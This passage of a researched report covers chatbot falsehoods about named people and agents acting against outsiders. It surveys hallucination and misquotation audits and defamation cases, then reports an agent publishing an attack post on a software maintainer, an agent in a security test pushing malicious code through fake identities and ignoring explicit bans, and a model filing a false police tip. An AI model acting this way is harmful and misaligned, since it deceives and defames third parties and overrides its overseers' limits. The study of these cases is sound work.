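The share of all questions shows how often a chatbot is wrong in general, but the last row may be the better guide for someone like Marrowby. A model that knows nothing about her can answer a question about her correctly only by luck, so nearly every such question belongs in the group that Artificial Analysis counts. To use invented numbers, if one chatbot had a rate of 60% and another 5%, and both guessed about her as readily as they did in the test, the first would make something up 60% of the time and the second 5%.

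That comparison is rough. Models may decline more often when a name is completely unfamiliar, as the experiments on "Michael Batkin" suggest, and chatbots with a search engine are a different case. Still, if chatbots differ that much in how readily they guess, a private person's risk of being described falsely depends a good deal on which chatbot other people use.

### News answers and altered quotations

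Models graded most of the biographies above. The largest audit here to use human judges is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, to the free version of each chatbot. The questions came from audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?". Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the chatbot had presented opinion as fact or added its own slant. They could record "some" or "significant" problems.

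The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other chatbots, but almost entirely because of its sourcing. All four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

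Being famous only partly protected people from errors. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 14% of the answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?", one of the easiest questions in the set. The figure was 40% for the question about Orbán, though that question asks for a judgement as well as facts.

When a chatbot misattributes a claim, it can also make a false statement about the source it names. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, the chatbot presented jokes from one of the station's satirical programmes as news, credited them to Radio France, and linked to a British newspaper's video that did not contain them. The station's evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading false information under Radio France's name. In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of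 its work contained errors.

The journalists found significant problems with the quoted words in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, although Copilot also quoted people least.

Some quotations were almost right. The BBC asked Perplexity about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Perplexity's source quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The model seems to have paraphrased the sentence and kept the quotation marks. The meaning is similar, but mitigation and compensation are different demands, and in a pay dispute somebody might well hold Graham to the one she did not make. The same answer contained two more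 quotations, credited to the union and the city council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

In other cases, a chatbot attributed real words to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly attributed the words to a minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. It also misquoted Justin Trudeau as describing American tariffs as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", which several news outlets had summarised as denouncing a stupid trade war. ChatGPT seems to have turned their summary into a quotation.

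A small error in the order of events can also be unfair. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the murder. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. A BBC journalist called the error "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said it would have led to an editorial complaint. An automatic fact-checker might miss this kind of error because the people and events are all real.

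The chatbots had improved since a similar BBC test in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC checked, the share with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second, a change more likely to hide an improvement than to create one. The samples were modest, at 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

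However, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 3% in the first round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) across all the broadcasters in the second.

The 45% figure may not apply to chatbots in general. The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type and which gave the chatbots an extra chance to misattribute things. The judges worked for the organisations whose journalism was at stake, and they applied newsroom standards. The models are also more than a year old. These objections apply less to the finding about quotations, because anyone can compare a quotation with its source.

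### One life checked against its records

Auditors can check claims about news stories and famous people against public records, but to check claims about a private person's life they need that person's papers. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) used her own papers to check a book that ChatGPT had drafted in the summer of 2025 about her life. The book had 366 short first-person entries, one for each day of the year, each built around a personal anecdote.

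Renze had AI agents compare every anecdote with her two memoirs, her other published writing and talks, and various notes and records. They sorted the entries as follows:

| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| The records confirm the scene | 12 |
| Real people or places, but an invented or unsupported scene | 227 |
| Nothing in the records resembles it | 108 |
| The records contradict it | 19 |

In total, 354 of the 366 entries (97%) failed the check. Only the 19 contradicted entries, about 5%, are known to be false. Others that failed may be true, because people don't write down everything that happens to them. The contradicted entries described children Renze does not have and ocean voyages she never made, and some of these inventions appeared on several days.

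AI agents did nearly all of the marking, which Renze admits is circular. Two more AI raters each reviewed a sample of 60 entries; one failed 58 and the other 59. They agreed less on the type of failure, especially when an entry set an unsupported claim in a real workplace. The count of confirmed scenes is therefore more reliable than the split between the second and third rows of the table.

A more serious objection is that the task gave ChatGPT little choice but to invent personal anecdotes. It had to produce them from quotations, and its documented instructions contained a template, two example entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not Renze's records. The 97% is therefore almost no guide to how often a chatbot errs when someone asks it a plain question.

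In a more informative follow-up experiment, Renze gave the same instructions to two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, for 60 of the days, and the raters could not confirm any scene from either. Renze then reran GPT-5.4 with excerpts from the records and instructions to use only what they supported and to say when it did not know. The raters confirmed 10 of the 60 scenes. Some of the other 50 may have been true, since the raters also saw only excerpts. Having the right documents helped, but the model still filled gaps despite being told not to.

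The confirmed entries were mostly well-documented facts about Renze's career or stories she had told in public for years. The other entries often placed a real employer or a real boat in a scene that nobody could confirm. A stranger who checked the employer would find it correct and might reasonably believe the scene too.

### Obscure names and ordinary questions

Renze's audit is the only one of these that checks claims about a person's life against private records, and its one subject has published two memoirs. FActScore covers notable people, the EBU's questions cover the news, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts. None of these audits measures how often chatbots make false statements about private individuals, such as a local bookkeeper.

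An auditor can check a chatbot's biography of a senator against an encyclopaedia, but most people have no such reference. Volunteers could help by letting researchers ask chatbots about them and then marking the answers themselves. To measure how often chatbots confuse one person with another, the researchers would also want pairs of volunteers with nearly the same name.

The questions in these tests are a problem as well as the names. Tests built from known facts use questions that have an answer, such as where someone was born. A landlord is more likely to type "Any red flags about Tilda Marrowby?", and for most people the right answer is "no" or "I don't know". Such a question invites the model to produce something negative. The German case about the two Munich publishers arose from a search of this kind. A chatbot could do very well on questions about birthplaces and universities and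 still make damaging false claims when someone asks about a person's faults.

A few studies have used real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 question-and-answer pairs from 400 real conversations with 25 different models, and found hallucinations in 251 of the answers (31%). In 157 of these, the model contradicted a fact about the world. In most of the others, it contradicted something the user had written. Mathematics and dates had the highest rates, at 60% each.

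OpenAI reports lower figures for questions like those ChatGPT users ask. In its August 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o. These figures are lower than the 31% partly because they count only major errors, and partly because the models are newer and have access to the web. They cover conversations about every subject, and most questions to a chatbot are not about a named person.

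### A worked estimate

How many people read a damaging falsehood about somebody on an ordinary day? In principle the sum is simple:

damaging readings = questions about people × share of answers with a serious error × share of those errors that would damage the person

Suppose that people ask chatbots 10 million questions a day about individuals who are not famous, that 5% of the answers contain a serious error, and that one in 100 of those errors is damaging, such as an invented criminal conviction, while the rest are things like the wrong university. Chatbots would then give 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5,000 damaging answers a day. All three inputs are assumptions, though the 5% is close to OpenAI's figure for gpt-5-thinking on questions of all kinds.

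The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two as they were.

| Input changed | Low value | Readings a day | High value | Readings a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a day | 1 million | 500 | 100 million | 50,000 |
| Answers with a serious error | 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Errors that are damaging | 0.1% | 500 | 10% | 50,000 |

The estimate ranges from 10 readings a day, with all three inputs at their low values, to 2 million, with all three at their high values. A regulator cannot tell from so wide a range whether the problem is large or small. Audits have concentrated on the error rate, which is the least uncertain input here, so research on the other two would help more. A chatbot company could estimate the number of questions from its own records and have people read a sample of the wrong answers to see how many were damaging.

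The inputs also depend on one another, which multiplying three averages doesn't account for. Questions about a person's honesty or criminal record will produce more damaging errors than questions about a career, and questions about obscure people probably produce more errors of both kinds.

The total also doesn't show how the damaging readings are spread across people. Suppose 10,000 people like Marrowby are each the subject of 20 questions a year. With the middle values for the error rate and the damaging share, that gives 200,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 100 damaging readings a year. If the errors are independent accidents, about 100 people suffer one each. Most may never notice, and someone who asks the same question again will probably get a better answer.

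But if a chatbot has confused Marrowby with the fraudster, it may well make the same mistake every time. The same 100 readings would then be about only five of the 10,000 people, and everyone who looked up one of those five that year, including every prospective client, would read the same accusation.

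## Documented cases of harm to named people and businesses

Individual cases are the best evidence of whether a false statement lost someone a job or a customer, because error rates don't measure those effects. Five cases are detailed enough to follow from the output to its effects. In the three earliest, nobody has shown a financial loss. In the other two, people reportedly cancelled a concert and several solar contracts because of Google's AI Overviews.

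### A mayor, a professor and a court reporter

In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, a rural district north-west of Melbourne, what ChatGPT was writing about him. Hood had worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank in the early 2000s, and had alerted the authorities that foreign officials were being bribed. ChatGPT wrote that he was one of the guilty and had gone to prison, though he had never been charged. It remains unclear what kind of error this was.

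In March 2023, Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the error. Reuters reported that a lawsuit would be the first defamation suit over ChatGPT's output, but Hood never filed one. OpenAI later put a filter on his name. His lawyers argued that an elected official depends on his reputation. They did not know how many people had read the claim, and there is no record of lost votes or income.

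Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, learned from fellow law professor Eugene Volokh that ChatGPT had falsely accused him of sexual harassment. Volokh had asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example named Turley and cited a *Washington Post* article. No one had made the accusation, and the article did not exist. Volokh thought that three of the five examples were false. Asking for five examples with quotations probably made ChatGPT more likely to invent some.

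Turley wrote about the experience in a *USA Today* column and denied the accusation. When *Post* reporters then put the question to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it repeated the accusation and cited his column. Turley called the episode chilling but reported no lost work. OpenAI later filtered his name too.

Martin Bernklau had reported on trials around Tübingen, in south-west Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot, which described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered and gave his home address and telephone number. Chatbots usually conflate people with similar names, but Bernklau and the offenders did not have similar names. His byline appeared on many articles about their crimes. If that caused the error, judges, defence lawyers and expert witnesses run the same risk.

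Bernklau is the only person known to have read the false statements. He went to the public prosecutor, who declined to act because no human had written them. The false answers disappeared after a data-protection authority in Bavaria raised the matter with Microsoft, but they returned within days.

The people known to have read these false claims were unlikely to do much damage. Bernklau knew the truth about his own life, Volokh checked the claims, and the people who warned Hood had evidently seen something wrong. A voter or an editor who believed such a claim would have had little reason to contact the person it was about, so the lack of a documented loss is only weak evidence that there was none.

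### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, was due to play in December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Some members of the community saw a Google AI Overview that falsely described him as a convicted sex offender on the national register. The National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that, according to his statement of claim, the concert was cancelled because of their complaints. The radio station CKOM reported that the First Nation confronted MacIsaac with the summary before cancelling and later publicly apologised to him.

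MacIsaac says the summary drew on articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Google's later results support this account. The National Post found that by May 2026, a search for the other man's offences brought up a warning against linking them to the musician. Searches for MacIsaac's name produced summaries that mentioned the removed errors. These corrections are accurate, but they may introduce the accusation to people who look him up and had never heard it.

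This is the clearest of the five cases because people other than MacIsaac read the claim and acted on it. The evidence comes partly from the organisation that cancelled the concert, which had no obvious reason to invent a mistake of its own. The cancellation is evidence against a defendant who argues that nobody takes an AI summary at face value.

The harm went beyond one booking. A few days after learning of the summary, MacIsaac went on stage for another performance afraid that someone might attack him. "I don't know how long this will follow me," he said in the interview that CKOM published.

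In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for at least C$1.5 million. He argued that the company was liable for the statements, for the foreseeable repetition that led to the cancellation, and for the system's defective design. He also said in his claim that Google had not contacted him, apologised, or admitted that the statements were untrue. In December Google had said only that it changes its summaries often and uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve them.

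The suit lasted less than six months. MacIsaac's side filed a notice to discontinue it on July 29, as the radio station 105.9 The Region (2026) reported three weeks later. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the case ended. Plaintiffs drop lawsuits because they have settled, they have run out of money or patience, or their lawyers have found a weakness, so the notice alone is not evidence for either side.

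Canadian law leaves open whether Google can defend an AI Overview under *Crookes v. Newton* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that linking to a defamatory page is not publication if the link does not itself repeat or endorse the statement. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case against Google, told the National Post that the company would struggle to use this defence because it publishes its own summary of what it finds. Earlier in 2026, Quebec's appeal court ordered Google to pay a businessman C$1.5 million for keeping a link to a false story about a criminal conviction in its results even after he proved that he had none. That ruling rests on Quebec's Civil Code, and Winkler doubted that it would carry much weight in other provinces.

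### Wolf River Electric

Google's AI Overviews told people who searched for Wolf River Electric, a company that sells and installs solar panels from Isanti, Minnesota, that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. In the complaint that accompanies its *Summons* (2025), the company says that its employees discovered the false statements on about September 2, 2024.

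The details varied with the search. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River among solar lenders, although it does not lend money. The attorney general had sued solar companies and lenders in those years, but not Wolf River.

Wolf River calls the statements fabricated, but the model may have conflated material about the firm with real lawsuits against other companies. One of the Overviews cited four sources. According to the complaint, two of them, a press release from the attorney general and a local news item, never mention Wolf River. The other two were a newspaper article about hidden fees in the solar business and a customer review. The complaint alleges only that these two don't contain particular claims, such as one about a lawsuit against the firm.

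Google's search box also suggested the phrase "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google says its suggestions reflect common searches, so customers who heard of a lawsuit and searched for it may have caused Google to suggest the same search to others. A Reddit user repeated the claim in February 2025, and Wolf River alleges that competitors did too. Some Overviews explained how to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers did so.

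Wolf River's complaint lists four lost customers in March 2025, with these prices and reasons:

| Date | What the customer did | Price | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Cancelled a contract | $39,680 | Lawsuits that came up when he "Googled" the firm |
| March 4 | Turned down a proposal | $26,400 | Online research about the attorney general's lawsuit |
| March 5 | Cancelled a contract | $150,000 | The statements on Google |
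| March 11 | A non-profit cancelled two projects | $174,044 | "Several lawsuits" involving the attorney general's office |

The evidence for Google's role is stronger in some rows than in others. The customer with the $150,000 contract complained about the statements on Google and left even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that they were false. The non-profit did not mention Google in the words that the complaint quotes, and it might have heard of the supposed lawsuits from Reddit or a competitor. That could still be damage from the original error, but it would be harder to prove.

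These four customers account for about $390,000 in losses. In a letter served with the complaint, Wolf River put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and in June 2025 it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. The itemised losses are less than 2% of the 2024 figure, and all of them date from 2025.

That gap does not refute the larger claim. Losing $390,000 every nine days would come to about $16 million over a year. But those nine days came just before the lawsuit, when the firm had good reason to look for such cases, so they may not be typical. The figures are also prices rather than profits, and Wolf River did not have to buy panels for systems it never installed. Some customers may have grown wary of solar firms because of the genuine lawsuits. Comparing cancellations at Wolf River with those at similar Minnesota installers, before and after the Overviews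 appeared, would help separate these effects.

The order of events also needs checking. PPC Land reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024 and that executives then searched for the firm, but it dates that search to September 2. If the cancellations started only after the search, customers' explanations could not have led to the discovery.

Google replied that "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had "acted quickly to fix it". But PPC Land reported that on November 11, 2025, eight months after the lawsuit began, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim about the attorney general. Google may have corrected the answers to some searches and missed others.

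The courts have so far decided only where the case should be heard. Google moved it to federal court, which a defendant may do when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The defendant has 30 days to do this once it can tell that the case qualifies. Google received Wolf River's letter with the $24.7 million figure on March 14, 2025, but did not move the case until June 9, 87 days later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the order of January 9, 2026, in which Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to state court.

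The order does not address whether Google is liable, and no court appears to have ruled on that question since. The order may still affect the outcome, because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases before trial than state judges. The Volokh Conspiracy describes Wolf River's position as considerably stronger than that of some earlier plaintiffs, since the firm does not seem to be a public figure and can point to specific lost business.

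### Four kinds of harm

The harms in these cases are lost income, fear for safety, distress, and time spent correcting the false statements. In the table, "admitted" means someone other than the victim has acknowledged the harm, and "alleged" means the evidence is the victim's own account. No court has found any of these harms proved.

| Harm | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | MacIsaac lost a concert | Cancellation admitted by the First Nation; damages alleged |
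| Lost income | Wolf River lost four named deals and, it says, many more | Alleged |
| Fear for safety | MacIsaac feared an attack on stage | Alleged |
| Distress | Turley and MacIsaac described being shaken | Alleged |
| Time spent on correction | Hood, Bernklau and Wolf River turned to lawyers or officials | Steps on record; hours and costs unknown |

The evidence for these alleged harms varies widely in quality. Wolf River can produce contract numbers and correspondence, which Google's lawyers can test by questioning the customers. Nobody can check MacIsaac's fear that way, though the accusation makes it easy to believe. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft over a machine-written article on its news site that falsely linked him to a sexual misconduct trial. He called the experience "traumatizing", PPC Land reports. Courts can award damages for distress, but case reports offer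 no sound way to compare distress between people.

A false accusation can also make someone fear for their safety even if few people believe it. A musician loses bookings only if organisers take the accusation seriously, but one believer who is prepared to use violence is enough to make a stage dangerous. Bernklau faced a further risk because Copilot supplied his address along with the accusation. There is no report that anybody went to his home.

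The most common harm is probably the time people spend correcting false claims, because they may have to do so even when no reader believes the claim. Turley had to deny an accusation that Volokh had already checked. Corrections may also achieve little. Bing used Turley's denial as a source for the accusation, the false answers about Bernklau came back, and one of Wolf River's customers left after hearing the chief executive's explanation.

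### Why cases give no rate

Few of these people are as ordinary as Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper. Hood held public office, Turley could write about his experience in a national newspaper, and Bernklau is a journalist. Wolf River is Minnesota's largest solar contractor, according to PPC Land. Other known plaintiffs include the author James Keene and the activist Robby Starbuck.

A case becomes known only if the victim finds out about the false statement and makes it public. Prominence helps with both, so the known cases are not good evidence that chatbots mainly harm prominent people. Friends and strangers tell a well-known person what a chatbot has written. After the first news stories, MacIsaac received offers of legal help from around the world. He told the National Post that he had sued partly for people without his public profile, "Joe Smith or whoever else".

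Reported cases can greatly overrepresent prominent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false statements harm 10,000 private people and 100 prominent ones. If 5% of the private people find out and 2% of those go public, there will be 10 reported cases. If 80% of the prominent people find out and half of those go public, there will be 40 more. Prominent people would then make up 80% of the reported cases but about 1% of the victims.

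Some cases involving private people become known because those people happen to look themselves up. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, found a serious accusation when he asked ChatGPT about himself. Others could learn of a false claim from people who reject them, as Wolf River did from its customers, but landlords and employers rarely give rejected applicants a reason.

Anyone who reads only court rulings could underestimate how often chatbots' false statements cause people real losses. Nina Brown, a media-law professor at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle the cases in which they are vulnerable, according to PPC Land. If so, published rulings will come disproportionately from weaker claims, and confidential settlement terms will hide some of the better evidence.

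Other errors make the harm look greater than it is. A firm that loses customers for several reasons has an incentive to blame the one for which it can sue a wealthy company, and a reporter is more likely to write about an invented conviction than an invented job title. The known cases therefore probably omit most victims and overstate some of the losses, and there is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

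The number of reported cases cannot show whether the problem is getting better or worse. More people now use chatbots, and more lawyers know that they can sue over the output, so reported cases could rise even while the share of false answers falls.

To estimate how often this harm occurs, researchers would need a sample of people who were not chosen because of a complaint. They could ask randomly selected landlords, employers and small-business customers whether an AI answer had recently discouraged them from dealing with someone, and then check what the AI said against the facts. The survey would include cases that the victims never found out about. Its estimate would probably be too low, because some people would have forgotten where they got a bad impression and others would not admit to having relied on a chatbot.

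## Agents that write about or contact people who are not their users

Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because people searched for his name and believed what they read. An agent can spread statements about a person even if nobody searches for that person's name. Its operator, the person or company that runs it, gives it a goal and perhaps an email account or a blog, and the agent works out what to write and whom to send it to.

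When ChatGPT accused Jonathan Turley, the only known reader of the answer was a law professor, who checked it. An agent that posts its own drafts lacks this safeguard, because nobody reads them first. If one message fails, the agent can send another, or invent a second person to send it, with almost no effort. The people it writes about may have no way of telling whose agent it is.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

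Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, and helps decide which changes go into it. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The account belonged to an AI agent, also known as MJ Rathbun, that ran on OpenClaw, a new program for setting up personal agents. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that had his name in its title and accused him of prejudice, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

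Shambaugh had more ordinary reasons for rejecting the agent's code. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, to spare its volunteers work. He had also set this task aside for beginners to learn from, and writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the same code from a person.

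The agent took a real event, the rejection, and supplied a discreditable motive. A motive is much harder to disprove than an invented conviction, which can be checked against court records, and an American court might treat "prejudice" as opinion, which is difficult to sue over. The post persuaded people. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked to its blog and not to his account. His estimate is an impression of comments about himself, but people who had read only one side plausibly tended to take it.

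The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair without contacting Shambaugh, and it included quotations from him that he had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh guesses that someone asked a chatbot to collect quotations from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot invented some when it could not open the page.

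One of the invented quotations had Shambaugh warning that false content could join a "persistent public record". He holds roughly that view, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the quotation. He noticed because he knew what he had written. Unlike in the agent's case, a newsroom could have checked the model's output before publication, but nobody there compared the quotations with his blog.

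### What is known about the operator

At first nobody knew who ran MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh later reported, in a post copied on Longterm Wiki, that the operator had come forward anonymously. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

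The six days are the easiest part of the account to check because the agent acted publicly on GitHub. Much of the rest comes from an unnamed person with a reason to play down their role.

Before the operator appeared, Shambaugh had set out two possibilities. A human might have told the agent to write the attack, or told it in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the attack might have resulted from the agent's "soul" document, a text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The default version includes instructions to be helpful, to "have opinions" and to be resourceful before asking. Shambaugh thought it possible that the agent had treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose and written an indignant blog post as a resourceful, opinionated response.

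The two explanations are hard to separate because both the operator and the agent can edit the soul document. A line about fighting back could have come from either.

Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when people ask through the companies' websites. A commenter under his post replied that the operator could instead have asked for an emotional response to discrimination, which a model might well write. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic cites the case as a warning sign of "agentic misalignment", its name for certain harmful behaviour by autonomous models. The label fits best if the agent acted on its own initiative, which is disputed.

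### Claude Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

A test in July 2026 is much better documented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the test conditions differed from those of public use.

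Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives the count for Claude Mythos 5.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed at the exercise and turned to a software project whose developers had nothing to do with it. It submitted malicious code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that after an outside developer examined some of the code and warned the maintainers, the agent created another false identity, which vouched for the change by email and in the public discussion. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the agent also told a maintainer,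 "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainers did not accept the code, and the agent was still pressing them when the run reached its limit.

Most of these false statements were made to third parties rather than about them. But an invented person publicly contradicted the developer's warning, which was correct. If the maintainers had believed the invented person, the developer would have looked like a false accuser.

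AISI wrote in August that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) said more firmly that the incident caused none. Neither statement seems to include the time that maintainers spent dealing with people who did not exist. AISI also acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

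Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not told it to avoid social engineering either, having thought that unnecessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also prohibited the intended solution, which made the exercise nearly impossible within the rules. The mistake does not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

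### What the replays found

Both organisations then replayed the worst run by restarting the model from saved points in its record, sometimes after editing the record. They simulated the internet so that nothing could reach real people. Anthropic's figures come from Bot Mutiny's account, and AISI's come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

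| Where the replay of Mythos 5 began | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early (Anthropic) | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early (Anthropic) | Its own reasoning noted that real people might be harmed | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | Evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
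| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | 16 edits indicating a real, unrelated maintainer | Continued in every replay |
| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | The same edits and an explicit order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

A reminder about real people made a large difference before the attack but very little once it was under way. Anthropic suggests "momentum" as an explanation. However, the edits also differed in wording and placement, so timing may not account for the whole difference. At the late stage, a direct order had far more effect than evidence about the victim, but the model still violated an explicit ban 12% of the time, which is too often to consider it under control.

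AISI also questioned the model separately. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, correctly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. A company that tests a model only by asking what it would do could therefore miss this behaviour.

When Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, it often gave poor reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They think this suggests "motivated reasoning" towards finishing the task, but say their evidence about the cause is indirect.

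Newer Claude models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did better in Anthropic's replays, starting the attack in 0% to 13% of them, depending on the model. In AISI's replays, however, Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, even in situations where it said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. AISI's replays started at a later point, so Mythos 5.1 may be less likely than older models to start an attack but may still continue one already in its record.

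AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond this incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect a test of whether they behave as their developers intend, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better dispositions, or they may just be better at recognising a test.

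By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs, its output correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

### Instruction or disposition

An agent can deceive outsiders even without a difficult goal. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the company's disclosure, says the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. The tip named nobody, and the police system flagged it as spam, but an invented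 witness account could lead detectives to investigate an innocent person.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

These two cases show that an agent can deceive outsiders without its operator wanting it to. That makes it more plausible that MJ Rathbun's attack began with the agent, but it isn't evidence of what happened that day, when a different system was running under different instructions. Instructions still matter. An explicit ban stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 replays, and Haiku 4.5 did something its instructions didn't cover. An operator can cause an attack by asking for one, or by giving an agent a goal and a blog without setting any limits.

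To settle the Shambaugh case, investigators would need everything the agent received between the rejection and the blog post. A message from the operator asking for a reply would suggest that the agent was acting on instructions. If there was no such message, they would need the soul document as it stood then, and a record of who wrote each line. The model's outputs would show which company's model drafted the post and whether the agent waited for approval before publishing.

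They could then replay the rejection many times, as AISI did, with the operator's soul document and with the default one. If the model attacked Shambaugh about equally often with both, the operator's wording probably made little difference. Shambaugh asked for statistics on when the agent was active, but these are weaker evidence, because activity around the clock would suggest automation without showing who had the idea for the post.

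The operator holds most of these records and could alter them. The model companies may have copies that are harder to fake, but each would have only the part that passed through its own model. Companies can search such records on a large scale. In a September 2026 assessment of other incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. But those were Anthropic's own records, and no company has the complete record of MJ Rathbun. Even a complete log might leave doubt about why the agent acted as it did, since a model's written reasoning does not necessarily reflect what caused its behaviour.

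### When nobody knows whose agent it is

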